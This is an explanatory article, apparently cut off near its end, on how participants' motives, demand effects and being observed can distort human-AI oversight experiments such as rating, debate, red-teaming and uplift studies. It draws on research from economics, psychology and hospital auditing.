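# Motivated participants and demand effects in human-AI oversight experiments

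## What is an oversight experiment, and how can participants' motives distort it?

An oversight experiment is a study of how well people can judge, supervise or find faults in the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with or without help. AI companies, government bodies and universities run these studies to learn whether people can still catch a system's mistakes when it knows more than they do, and which tools or procedures make this easier. The results depend on the judgments of participants, who are usually paid. Participants notice that they are in a study, form ideas about its purpose, and want things from it, and each of these can affect the result.

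### The people and their tasks

Nobody can write down good behaviour by an AI system as a list of rules, so developers usually ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better, and train a model on the replies. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was an early argument that this makes alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, partly a subject for experiments on humans. People have biases, lack expert knowledge and can only think for so long, so not all the uncertainty lies in the machine learning. How these limits interact with a particular training method is a question about psychology that only experiments can settle. The AI systems of 2019 could not argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with humans in their place. The error they feared most was an experiment reporting success for a method that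 fails, and participants who want to please a hopeful researcher make that error more likely.

Later AI systems still depend on people. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out that common training methods need people to judge outputs accurately, and that unreliable feedback rewards answers that only look good. Their participants were raters, people who score or compare AI outputs, often for pay and often to produce training data. Each rater saw one sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot, such as a claim that certain nutrients fertilise algae. The rater then searched the web and marked the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed.

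In an oversight experiment, a judge decides which answer is correct after reading AI arguments or advice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person guessed alone, questioned a chatbot that was right about three of the four, and then answered again. In a method called debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.

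Red-teamers look for harmful or faulty behaviour in a system before others find it. A typical assignment might be to spend an afternoon trying to get an unreleased chatbot to explain how to make a poison, despite its refusals. There is no list of known faults to check the results against, and often no comparison group, so the number of faults reported depends heavily on how hard the person looked.

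In an uplift study, subjects work on a task with or without access to an AI, and researchers compare the two groups. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run these studies. One described a cybersecurity study in which subjects play attackers in a laboratory copy of a computer environment. Governments and developers use results from uplift studies when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Raters can also be study subjects. Jain and colleagues' raters, for example, were subjects in a comparison of assisted with unassisted work.

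### Five influences on a participant

Suppose a rater who checks sentences with an AI assistant is more accurate than raters who work alone. The assistant may have caused the difference, but so may several other factors.

A participant may guess what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists call the cues that give away a study's purpose demand characteristics, which Martin Orne defined in 1962 as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". A demand effect is the change in behaviour that results from a participant's belief about what the researcher wants. The cues can be faint. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, the psychologists Corneille and Lush report that Orne's list included campus rumour, the recruitment notice and the experimenter. Orne also remarked that anyone who takes a test twice, with a treatment in between, will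 realise that the researcher expects a change. Recchia and colleagues' judges were in that position because they answered, talked to the chatbot, and answered again.

A rater may also work differently because she knows she is being observed or studied, whatever the study's hypothesis. This is called a Hawthorne effect. For example, she may double-check her sources if she knows that the software logs every click, even if she has no idea what the study is about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of rules for experiments that randomly assign access to AI, groups Hawthorne effects with novelty, the excitement of a new tool that wears off with use. It is better to separate them, because observation can affect both assisted and unassisted raters, while novelty affects only those who have the tool.

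An expectancy effect is a change in performance or judgment caused by what participants expect the system to do. A demand effect starts from a belief about the researcher, and the two beliefs can lead to different ratings. For example, a rater may privately think the assistant is worthless but still call it helpful because she supposes that the people paying her built it. The mere existence of a study can also raise expectations. Recchia and colleagues observe that judges may assume a model is very capable because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Higher expectations do not always change performance or judgment, though. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants expected to do better with a computer mouse presented as AI-supported, but neither their measured performance nor their opinion of the device improved.

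A stake is a gain or loss to the participant, in money, career, reputation or loyalty, that depends on the study's result. An employee of the company that built the assistant has a stake, while a stranger recruited online usually does not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks investigators to declare their interests, especially any support from the company whose product is being tested, and lists conflicts of interest among the possible grounds for excluding a participant.

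Ordinary pay differs from a stake because it does not depend on the study's result. Recchia and colleagues paid £18.16 for taking part; Jain and colleagues paid by the hour. Corneille and Lush distinguish payment from demand characteristics for this reason. People who expect money generally do a decent job in return, which affects the data but has nothing to do with the hypothesis. The form of payment can still matter, since an hourly wage rewards time spent, while an accuracy bonus rewards answers that match a known correct answer.

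### From cue to response

A cue changes the data only if the participant forms a belief from it, wants to act on that belief, and finds a way to do so. Corneille and Lush's framework covers these steps as awareness of the hypothesis, motivation to comply with it, and strategy.

Participants may guess the study's hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or make no guess. Those who guess may want to confirm the hypothesis or, out of independence or irritation, to defeat it. A helpful participant who has misunderstood the study accidentally works against the researcher, and a hostile one who has the hypothesis backwards ends up supporting it. Researchers therefore cannot tell which way the results are biased just from knowing that participants want to help.

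A participant's strategy can be to fake a response, or to deliberately imagine the expected experience and so really have it. Corneille and Lush add a less familiar possibility, which they call phenomenological control, in which people produce the expected experience without being aware that they are doing so. They cite a 1966 experiment in which participants had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It contained none, yet about 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it. Sincere reports can therefore be distorted, and asking participants to be honest will not remove this kind of distortion.

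In Jain and colleagues' study, the assisted raters scored how helpful the AI fact-check had been after each sentence, on a scale that ran up to "extremely helpful". This question is a cue from which a rater may conclude that the researchers hope for a high score. She may want to oblige, and can do so with one click. Improving her accuracy to please them is harder, because wanting to help does not tell her whether a claim about algae is true. She can search for longer, or she can rely more on the assistant, which raises her accuracy where the assistant is right and lowers it where the assistant is wrong. Corneille and Lush built their framework for subjective experiences and left later effects on behaviour aside, so applying it to these changes in behaviour is an extension. If this extension is sound, participants' opinions of a system are more susceptible to demand effects than their scores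 against an answer key.

Knowing the hypothesis does not always change how participants behave. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling participants the hypothesis left the treatment effects unchanged. This result supports Corneille and Lush's separation of awareness from motivation.

### When distortions cancel

In a comparison, the people who get the help form the treated arm and those who do not form the control arm. The accuracy that a researcher records in each arm is the true accuracy plus whatever the participants' motives have added or taken away. Subtracting one arm from the other gives:

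observed difference = true difference + distortion in the treated arm − distortion in the control arm

If raters' true accuracy is 70% alone and 74% with an assistant, the assistant raises it by four percentage points.

| What motives do to accuracy | Treated arm | Control arm | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 70% | 4 points |
| Add 5 points in both arms | 79% | 75% | 4 points |
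| Add 5 points in the treated arm only | 79% | 70% | 9 points |
| Remove 5 points in the control arm only | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Add 5 points in the control arm only | 74% | 75% | −1 point |

Five extra points in both arms cancel out, but five extra points in the treated arm alone more than double the apparent benefit, and the error would not be visible in the scores. Changes in the control arm can distort the result just as much. Participants who know that others have an AI may lose heart and try less (resentful demoralization), or they may try to prove that they can manage without it (compensatory rivalry). In the table, rivalry makes a useful assistant look slightly harmful.

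A cue's effect on a comparison depends on whether it reaches both arms. Jain and colleagues used cues that reached both arms and cues that reached only one. Hoping to draw on raters' own motivation, they used a tutorial to tell every rater why checking AI output is important and to urge quality over quantity. Only the assisted raters also read that the assistant was still learning, could make mistakes and should be viewed critically. Comparing assisted with unassisted raters therefore measures the combined effect of the assistant and the warning. A developer may want to know exactly that if the assistant will carry the same warning in use. The study also compared several forms of assistance, and the warning is less likely to distort those comparisons because all the assisted raters saw it.

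A cue that reaches both arms can still affect them unequally. An arm that already scores 97%, for example, cannot gain five more points. A more serious problem is that motivation may change how much the assistance helps. Jain and colleagues found that their assistant stopped helping as raters improved with practice, and they suspect that it helps good raters less in general. Suppose both arms read the same stirring introduction, and it lifts unassisted raters from 70% to 76% but assisted raters only from 74% to 77%. The observed benefit of assistance would then shrink from four points to one.

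Claims about a level are more vulnerable because there is no second arm to subtract. If a study reports that judges reach 80%, and five of those points came from eagerness, the true figure is 75%. In the second row of the table, the difference is correct but both levels are wrong.

Comparisons between people and machines belong with the level claims, even though they look like differences, because extra effort by participants raises the human score without changing the score of an AI working alone. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI rater 87.7%, a gap that would take a large change in effort to close. In Recchia and colleagues' study, judges reached 71% after consulting a chatbot that scored 75% by itself. More careful judges could plausibly erase that four-point gap, and less careful ones could plausibly double it.

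Irving and Askell thought it might be enough to find that "method A is reliably better than method B", since such findings seemed more likely to hold for future AI than any absolute accuracy. The arithmetic of distortion is another reason to prefer relative findings. But some questions about oversight require absolute measurements, such as how many dangerous errors a human overseer would miss. Irving and Askell also suspected that debate improves the judgment of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the errors of those below it. Finding out whether people are above such a threshold also requires an absolute measurement.

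### Target motivation

Accuracy depends on how hard people try, so the "true" score in the formula has to be defined for a particular level of motivation. It is the score that the people to whom the result will apply would achieve under their own working conditions. Their motivation is the target motivation, which the study should reproduce. High or low motivation among participants is an error only if it differs from that target. If a developer plans to hire well-paid specialists and check their work, bored volunteers will make human oversight look worse than it will be. If the work will go to hurried contractors, enthusiastic participants will make oversight look better than it will be.

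Irving and Askell drew a related distinction between science and engineering. Most social science studies how people behave in everyday life, so an unusually diligent laboratory participant is a problem. Builders of an oversight system can choose their judges, train them and remove those who do badly, as long as the selection does not introduce bias. A diligent participant may therefore represent the workforce they intend to create, provided they do create it.

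Misuse studies have the opposite difficulty. Seven of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees aimed at least partly to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or other experts, whose motives and incentives differ from an attacker's. A student who gives up after an hour is a poor guide to someone who would persist for months. The study could underestimate or overestimate how much the AI helps attackers, because a persistent attacker might make better use of it or might succeed without it.

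The same test applies to the other influences. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered it often infeasible to keep participants from knowing whether they have an AI (blinding), because using the system is the task. Whether the resulting expectations count as an error depends on the claim. They bias the result if the claim is about what the model itself can do, but are part of the answer if it is about what happens when people who believe in AI are given it. Being observed also has a counterpart at work, wherever an employer audits an overseer's decisions. Guessing the hypothesis has the weakest counterpart, since there is no researcher to please outside a study, though an overseer paid by a developer may know what the developer would like her to find.

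## How much do people change their behaviour when they know what the researcher hopes to find?

Martin Orne came to this question through hypnosis. To find out whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does, he needed a task that fully awake people would refuse or soon abandon. Orne (1962) reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that he could not find one.

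In one experiment, each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on every sheet. The experimenter took the subject's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. The next version made the task plainly pointless by having subjects pick up a card after each sheet, with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still carried on for several hours, and explained afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. In a smaller demonstration, an experimenter asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups. They typically replied "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?"

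These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, and they are evidence of obedience more than of bias, because someone who adds digits all afternoon is following instructions without confirming anybody's hypothesis. Orne linked the two by arguing that student volunteers respect science and want the study to be useful, so they try to be a "good subject", which includes producing the result that the study is meant to show. He noticed that they often asked afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment. He also had one piece of direct evidence, from an earlier hypnosis study in which the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. But those subjects may have shown the effect first and then worked out the hypothesis from their own behaviour.

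Even without any bias towards a hypothesis, such persistence could make participants more patient checkers than the overseers whom they stand in for.

### Other ways to be a subject

Psychologists have since described participants with other aims. An apprehensive subject mainly wants to look competent or decent. A negativistic subject works against what she thinks the researcher wants, and an indifferent subject just wants to finish. Suppose four judges in a debate experiment realise that the researchers hope debate will work. The good subject praises the debates. The apprehensive judge tries to pick the right answer in every condition, and may hide that a debate confused her. The negativistic judge calls the method useless, and the indifferent judge clicks through to the end.

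Wanting to look good can conflict with wanting to help the researcher. Corneille and Lush describe a study by Nichols and Maner in which participants who scored higher on a measure of social desirability were less likely to act in line with a hypothesis the researchers had told them. Orne suspected that cues about a study's purpose have the most influence when they aren't obvious, because people who become fully conscious of the researcher's wishes go out of their way to be honest. Most later experiments measure demand effects by stating the hypothesis outright, so if he was right, they may miss the most influential cues.

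*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) distinguishes social demand effects, in which the participant feels pressure from the experimenter, from purely cognitive ones, in which she uses cues to work out what the task is. For example, a rater who sees a large panel of AI comments beside each answer may conclude that her job is to decide whether the comments are right, and stop looking for errors they leave out. She would do this even if she disliked the researchers. Greater anonymity would not change how she understands the task, but clearer instructions might.

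Zizzo also argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push towards the result that the experimenter predicts. If they push the other way and the predicted result still appears, the finding is more credible. Which direction is a problem therefore depends on what the researchers want to find. A developer that hopes to show that its model gives attackers no help would benefit if participants tried less hard when using the model, so the concern in that study is a demand effect that shrinks the difference between participants with and without the model.

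### Telling people what to do and measuring the change

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, made the cue part of the experiment. In their model, a participant chooses an action *a*, such as how much money to give away, to maximise

satisfaction = v(a) + φ × b × a

Here v(a) is what she gets from the action itself, φ is how much she wants to please the researcher, and b is her belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certain it is low actions) to +1 (certain it is high ones). If she does not care about pleasing the researcher (φ = 0) or has no idea which the researcher wants (b = 0), there is no demand effect. If neither is zero, she moves away from her natural choice until moving further would reduce v(a) by more than she gains from pleasing the researcher. The size of a demand effect therefore also depends on how quickly v(a) falls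 as she moves away from her natural choice.

Researchers cannot see b, but they can change it with a demand treatment, a study arm in which they tell participants which result they expect or want. De Quidt and colleagues used a weak and a strong version, each in both directions. The weak version began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will", then named a higher or lower action than normal. This wording was honest in both directions because the researchers did expect the instruction to have that effect. The strong version was a request that began "You will do us a favor if you", followed by an instruction to give more, or less, than normal.

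About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments in 2016 and 2017. Roughly 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from a panel representative of the US population. Each person did one of eleven standard economic tasks, and one group in the last experiment did theirs twice. In the dictator game, for instance, a player decides how to divide a dollar with a stranger. In the effort task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes.

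The table shows the gap between people whom the researchers encouraged to give higher responses and people whom they encouraged to give lower ones. The gap is in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals normally differ from one another.

| Task | Gap with weak treatments | Gap with strong treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing keys, no pay for the score | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys, 1 cent per 100 points | 0.08 | 0.23 |
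| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Giving to a stranger (dictator game) | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to someone who trusted you | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average of all eleven tasks | 0.13 | about 0.6 |

In the dictator game, people gave 32% of the dollar after the weak request for less and 38% after the weak request for more. After the strong requests, they gave 25% and 43%. Most of the gaps between the weak requests were too small to distinguish from zero, while all the gaps between the strong requests were clearly real. So people will oblige when asked for a favour, but they change their behaviour little when only told what the researcher expects.

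The key-pressing results are the most relevant to rating work, because they measure effort. The strong request changed unpaid effort about three and a half times as much as paid effort, as the model predicts if participants lose more by departing from their natural choice when they are paid. Fitting the model to these data, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that being sure the researcher wanted more presses was worth about 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the one-cent piece rate. But participants can't fully control whether their verdicts are correct, as they can with key presses.

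In the last of the seven experiments, 999 people did a task first without any request from the researchers and then with a strong one. About 65% changed their behaviour in the direction requested, 30% did not change it, and only 5% did the opposite. This counts against Orne's suspicion that obvious cues backfire, at least when the cue is a polite request about a dollar. Obvious cues may still backfire for judgments that people regard as a matter of honesty, such as whether a chatbot's answer is true.

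### How to put bounds on an effect

These treatments can also protect a particular finding. Write T for the average response that the treated group would give if nobody cared about the researcher's wishes, and C for the same average in the control group. The researcher wants T − C. She gives some people in each group a negative demand treatment (−) and others a positive one (+), and assumes that each true average lies between the two results:

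T₋ ≤ T ≤ T₊ and C₋ ≤ C ≤ C₊

The difference T − C is smallest when T is as low as it can be and C is as high as it can be. It is largest when T is high and C is low. Therefore

T₋ − C₊ ≤ T − C ≤ T₊ − C₋

Suppose that raters score their confidence in their verdicts from 1 to 10, and that the treated group has an AI assistant. With the assistant, average confidence is 5.9 under the negative treatment and 6.2 under the positive one. Without it, the averages are 5.4 and 5.7. The lower bound is 5.9 − 5.7 = 0.2 and the upper bound is 6.2 − 5.4 = 0.8. The assistant therefore raises confidence by between 0.2 and 0.8 points, and participants' wish to please cannot explain the whole effect. The interval is 0.6 wide because the gap between the negative and positive treatments is 0.3 in each group, so the bounds are wider on tasks where people respond strongly to requests. Sampling error widens the interval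 further.

de Quidt and colleagues applied this to the effect of pay on key pressing. Their ordinary estimate was 0.69 standard deviations. The weak treatments put it between 0.67 and 0.75, and the strong ones between 0.23 and 1.21. Even the strong bounds exclude zero, so pay really does raise effort.

The method works only if the deliberate cue outweighs whatever participants already believe, and researchers can't check this directly because they don't observe the true averages. For example, the raters without the assistant might like the researcher and have heard for weeks that she hopes for confident verdicts. If their natural score is 5.0 but they give 5.6, and one sentence asking for less confidence only brings them down to 5.4, the true value is below the supposed lower bound.

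There is a hint that real situations can affect behaviour more than the weak wording does. de Quidt and colleagues compared their dictator game results with five earlier studies that changed how anonymous the players were or, in Sierra Leone, whether a white foreigner was present. Those changes altered giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak wording and 42% for the strong wording. In two of the laboratory studies from the 1990s, the effect was at least about as large as that of the strong wording. The comparison is rough, because anonymity can affect generosity for reasons unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis, but it is still a reason to use the strong wording when participants and researchers meet.

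### Does knowing the hypothesis create false findings?

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes the difference between two groups, using five designs from political science and more than 12,000 participants. In one design, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed free speech. The other four concerned partisan news, military force against a country that might be a democracy, welfare for a lazy or an unlucky man, and job applicants with stereotypically white or black names.

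The researchers told some participants nothing about the purpose, gave others a hint, and told others the hypothesis. In a variation, they told one group to expect an effect in one direction and another group to expect the opposite. They compared the treatment effect among informed and uninformed participants. Informing people made no reliable difference. The one borderline result, in the news experiment, went against the hypothesis and did not recur when the researchers repeated that experiment.

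Mummolo and Peterson then told some participants the hypothesis and offered them an extra $0.25 if their answers supported it. On MTurk, the offer raised the effect by 14 percentage points in the military force experiment and by about five in the welfare experiment, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The offer made no detectable difference among participants from Qualtrics, a survey company. So at least some MTurk workers can produce a demand effect when they are paid to, but they did not when the researchers only stated the hypothesis.

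Inattention accounts for some of this. Only 33% of participants who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list afterwards, and stating it explicitly typically raised that figure by 10 to 22 points among the MTurk workers. If the statement newly informed 20% of people, and each of them shifted by ten points to help, the average would move by only two points, which would be hard to detect in a study of this size. The check may also be unreliable, since participants sometimes hide what they know. Corneille and Lush report that in Nichols and Maner's study, no participant admitted to knowing the hypothesis, although the researchers had stated it at the start. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance", because neither participants nor researchers want to discard the data.

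The reason for the null result hardly matters for an ordinary online survey, because inattentive participants will not bias that survey either, but it matters a great deal for predicting what attentive people would do. Mummolo and Peterson therefore looked separately at participants who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment in the same survey. Treatment effects were six points larger among these participants than among the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. If real, this difference would inflate an average effect from about 18 points to 21. When the researchers subtracted those three points from each of 40 published estimates, only two lost statistical significance.

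*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) also reports a null result, from preregistered studies with 2,254 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The tasks were a dictator game, a moral dilemma, and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. If the three experiments were of similar size and split people evenly, each had about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, but would probably have missed one of 0.13. The result therefore rules out large effects of stating the hypothesis in such studies, but is compatible with the small average effect that de Quidt and colleagues found.

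Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested how far a dishonest researcher could distort a result. They used the strong "favor" wording to push the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. In one task, people gave money to a food bank, and the researchers sometimes matched their donations. Among 236 students, matching raised the amount the charity received from $8.92 to $17.54. When the researchers asked for lower donations with matching and higher ones without it, matching still raised the amount by $6.20. None of the expected effects disappeared or reversed among the students, 756 MTurk workers or 732 people on Prolific.

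The shifts were also smaller than in 2016 and 2017. On MTurk, the strong requests moved people up by 0.15 standard deviations and down by 0.08, and on Prolific by 0.10 each way. The total gap was about 0.2, compared with 0.6 in de Quidt and colleagues' study. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that changes in the population of online workers, better quality controls or differences in design may explain the smaller gap.

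Opposite requests to the two arms did create false positives in one task. Earlier research had found that people show no special preference for money today over money tomorrow in this kind of task. With the opposite requests, both online samples showed a significant difference where there should have been none. The shift was small, but the samples were large enough to detect it. This matters for oversight researchers because they often compare two methods that may be equally good. Suppose that debate gives no benefit and a demand effect adds 0.2 standard deviations to the debate arm. A larger study is then more likely to report a significant difference. The chance is about one in six with 50 judges in each arm and about four in five with 400.

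### Where the effects have been larger

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited, that good design is normally enough to deal with them, and that bounding works well where doubts remain. All three worked on the experiments above, de Quidt on the bounding paper and the other two with Winichakul, so their review is not an independent judgment of that evidence. Their conclusion also assumes good design, which in experimental economics usually means anonymous choices, real money, and neutral descriptions that hide the hypothesis. The hypothesis is difficult to hide in a study where half the participants get a new AI tool.

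Psychology has more troubling cases, several of which involve an experimenter in the room. Corneille and Lush describe a dispute over the "weapons effect", the claim that merely seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. When Page and Scheidt repeated the experiment in 1971, they generally failed to find the effect, except in participants who knew the hypothesis and seemed willing to comply with it. In 2012 Doyen and colleagues tested the claim that words about old age make people walk slowly, and found that participants walked slower or faster depending on what their experimenter expected. No on-screen sentence in the economic experiments changed the direction of a result in this way.

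These are individual cases from disputed areas of research and cannot give a typical effect size, but they fit an old expectation that Mummolo and Peterson describe. Laboratory researchers are thought to give most of their cues through subtle signals in direct contact, so theory predicts the least demand in automated studies. Winichakul and colleagues' student sample does not provide the missing evidence on direct contact. Although they call it a laboratory population, the students took part online and heard recorded instructions.

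### From anonymous workers to a contracted team

Many oversight experiments closely resemble the null studies. A Prolific participant who spends twenty minutes judging AI answers and never speaks to a researcher is in almost the same position as Mummolo and Peterson's participants, so the null results probably apply to her. They may not apply as well to eight contractors who spend six weeks finding errors in AI-written code and discuss the work with the researchers every few days.

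| | Online null studies | Small contracted team |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Text on a screen | Regular calls and messages |
| Identity | An anonymous account | A name that the researchers know |
| Duration | Usually one short session | Weeks, with feedback |
| Awareness of the aim | A third could pick it from a list | Probably most people |
| Reason to please | Approval of one small task | More work, a reference, friendship |

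Almost every row points towards a larger effect. Talking to the researchers makes the contractors surer about what the researchers want (in the model, b moves towards −1 or +1) and probably makes them care more (φ rises). Feedback also helps with the practical step that many survey participants failed at, because a contractor who hears which reports pleased the team learns how to produce more of them. She may also know who built the system and so have expectations about the product itself.

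The contractors' errors are also likely to go in the same direction. If a researcher remarks in a meeting that the new tool seems to be working, all eight hear it. Averaging their results reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a belief they share. If the same people work both with and without the tool, as small teams often must, they also know which condition the remark was about.

But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. MTurk workers also depend on researchers, because they need high approval ratings to qualify for many tasks. Mummolo and Peterson considered them especially likely to show demand effects for this reason, yet telling them the hypothesis still did not change their behaviour. Professional reviewers may care more about their reputation for accuracy than about one client's hopes. Over weeks of conversation, a contractor might even learn that the researchers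 would welcome a failure, if the researchers mean it and show it. Scores against an answer key are also harder to shift than opinions.

For brief, anonymous studies, a reasonable guess is that demand shifts opinions by about 0.1 standard deviations and scored accuracy by less. For the contracted team, the strong treatments are a better guide than the weak ones, because asking for a favour is closer to a working relationship than stating an expectation. The results of those treatments suggest planning for a shift of 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations in opinions and effort. If individual raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points and the extra effort carried over fully, accuracy would shift by two to six points, enough to hide or double the benefit of an assistant that truly adds four. The effort would probably carry over only in part. But the shift in opinions and effort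 could also be larger than 0.6, since none of these experiments measured the effect of working together for several weeks.

The team could measure some of this itself by repeating a few tasks at the end of the study, now with a demand treatment. de Quidt and colleagues found that this gives similar bounds to recruiting separate groups, so even eight people can provide a rough check. But contractors who have known the researchers for weeks may not believe a demand treatment that contradicts everything they have heard, in which case the bounds will be too narrow. A better test would randomly assign some contractors to deal only with a coordinator who does not know the hypothesis, while the others talk to the researchers as usual. de Quidt and colleagues likewise named a comparison of online and laboratory participants as a natural next step, because social interaction with the experimenter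 may change how people respond.

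## How much does being observed change people's work?

A contractor who doesn't know what the researchers hope to find may still work harder because somebody is watching. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where engineers began varying the electric light in 1924 to see whether better lighting made people work faster. The workers were women who wound coils and assembled small switches called relays. Textbooks later reported that output rose after every change, even when the engineers restored the original poor light, and concluded that the women were responding to the attention.

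The economists Levitt and List (2011) found the records of the Hawthorne plant experiments in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Most experts had believed that the records no longer existed, and nobody had analysed them properly. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List called the patterns described in textbooks "entirely fictional".

The day of the week may explain part of the rise in output reported after lighting changes at the Hawthorne plant. The factory closed on Sundays, so the engineers changed the lamps then, and every new level of light began on a Monday. Levitt and List found that output rose by the same amount from Saturday to Monday whether or not the lighting had changed.

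The plant's records don't rule out a small Hawthorne effect, but they give little evidence of one. Output rose by about 10% in the first year and fell after the experiments paused in April, which looks like a Hawthorne effect. But in the second year the engineers varied the light in only one of the three rooms, and output rose in the other two as well. It then fell in all three the next summer, which suggests a seasonal pattern. In one analysis, output was 3–4% higher while experiments were running, but the difference vanished when Levitt and List compared only days in the same room and month. That comparison would miss an effect that built up slowly.

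### Nineteen studies and no single effect

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one in health research. Some asked people questions about their own behaviour, while others sent in an observer or made people aware that researchers were studying them. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind.

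The review reports many results as odds ratios. The odds of a behaviour are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. For the eight studies of observation or awareness, the combined ratio was 1.21. At that ratio, if half of unobserved people do something, about 55% of observed people do it. The five randomised trials that the reviewers could combine gave a ratio of only 1.06, with a margin of error that included 1.

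McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on these averages because the studies differed so much in their methods and findings. They conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect and any effect depends heavily on the task and setting. When researchers followed up with participants, the effects were mostly short-lived. Only two studies found any effect after six months, and both relied on participants' own reports.

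Oversight researchers therefore can't subtract a standard correction from their results. They have to look for settings that resemble their own, where skilled people do routine checks.

### Doctors and handwashing

One such setting is a medical consultation, where a doctor should ask certain questions and do certain examinations, much as a reviewer should make certain checks on an AI's answer. In 2005 Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu measured how many of these steps doctors completed at 11 health facilities in Arusha, Tanzania. Their team interviewed 320 patients as they left, which gave them a measure of quality before any observer arrived. A doctor from the team then sat in on consultations by 12 of the facilities' doctors. The observer gave no feedback, and the team told the doctors that the research would not affect them.

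The doctors normally completed about half of the required steps. Leonard and Masatu (2006) report that this share rose by 13 percentage points when the observer arrived, then fell steadily while the observer was still in the room, and was nearly back to normal between the 10th and 15th consultations. Their later analysis, *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (2008), puts the initial rise at about 10 points. Unobserved doctors at the same facilities did not change significantly, so having a research team in the building does not by itself explain the rise. The sample was small, with about six consultations per observed doctor before the observer arrived and 11 after.

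Doctors in government facilities reacted most to being observed. Leonard and Masatu argue that doctors elsewhere already faced more scrutiny from their employers and so had less room to increase their effort. If the same is true of raters, observation will improve work more in the less careful arm of an experiment and shrink the difference between the arms.

In three organisations, doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the observer had just arrived, but in a fourth they ordered fewer. The fourth organisation had asked its doctors to test for conditions that the patients' symptoms did not suggest. The doctors seem to have adjusted their testing towards what they thought a colleague would approve of.

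Less intrusive observation may change people's work less. Another Tanzanian study, *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews* (Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues, 2016), found only a modest sign of better practice on days when interviewers questioned patients as they left.

Observation had a larger effect in a hospital study. Many hospitals send auditors to watch whether staff clean their hands. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system to record every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months, and also tracked where the auditors were.

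| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| In the last few minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same dispensers a week earlier | 1.07 |

The increase occurred in the hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms. *Out of sight, out of mind*, a later study on two transplant wards by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, found that use rose about 2.5-fold in the room nearest the auditor. The effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* summarises other hospital comparisons, in which the gap between open and secret observation ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points.

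The threefold increase is a poor guide to how much observation improves judgment. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds and everyone knows what the auditor wants to see, but a correct verdict is harder to produce on demand. The Tanzanian result is closer to oversight work, but it also measures the steps doctors completed, not whether they reached the right diagnosis.

### When someone reviews a person's use of AI

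Working with an AI leaves a record of how often each person followed it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether people behave differently when they expect someone to look at that record. Image concerns are worries about how one appears to others, and they are non-instrumental when no money or future relationship depends on the impression.

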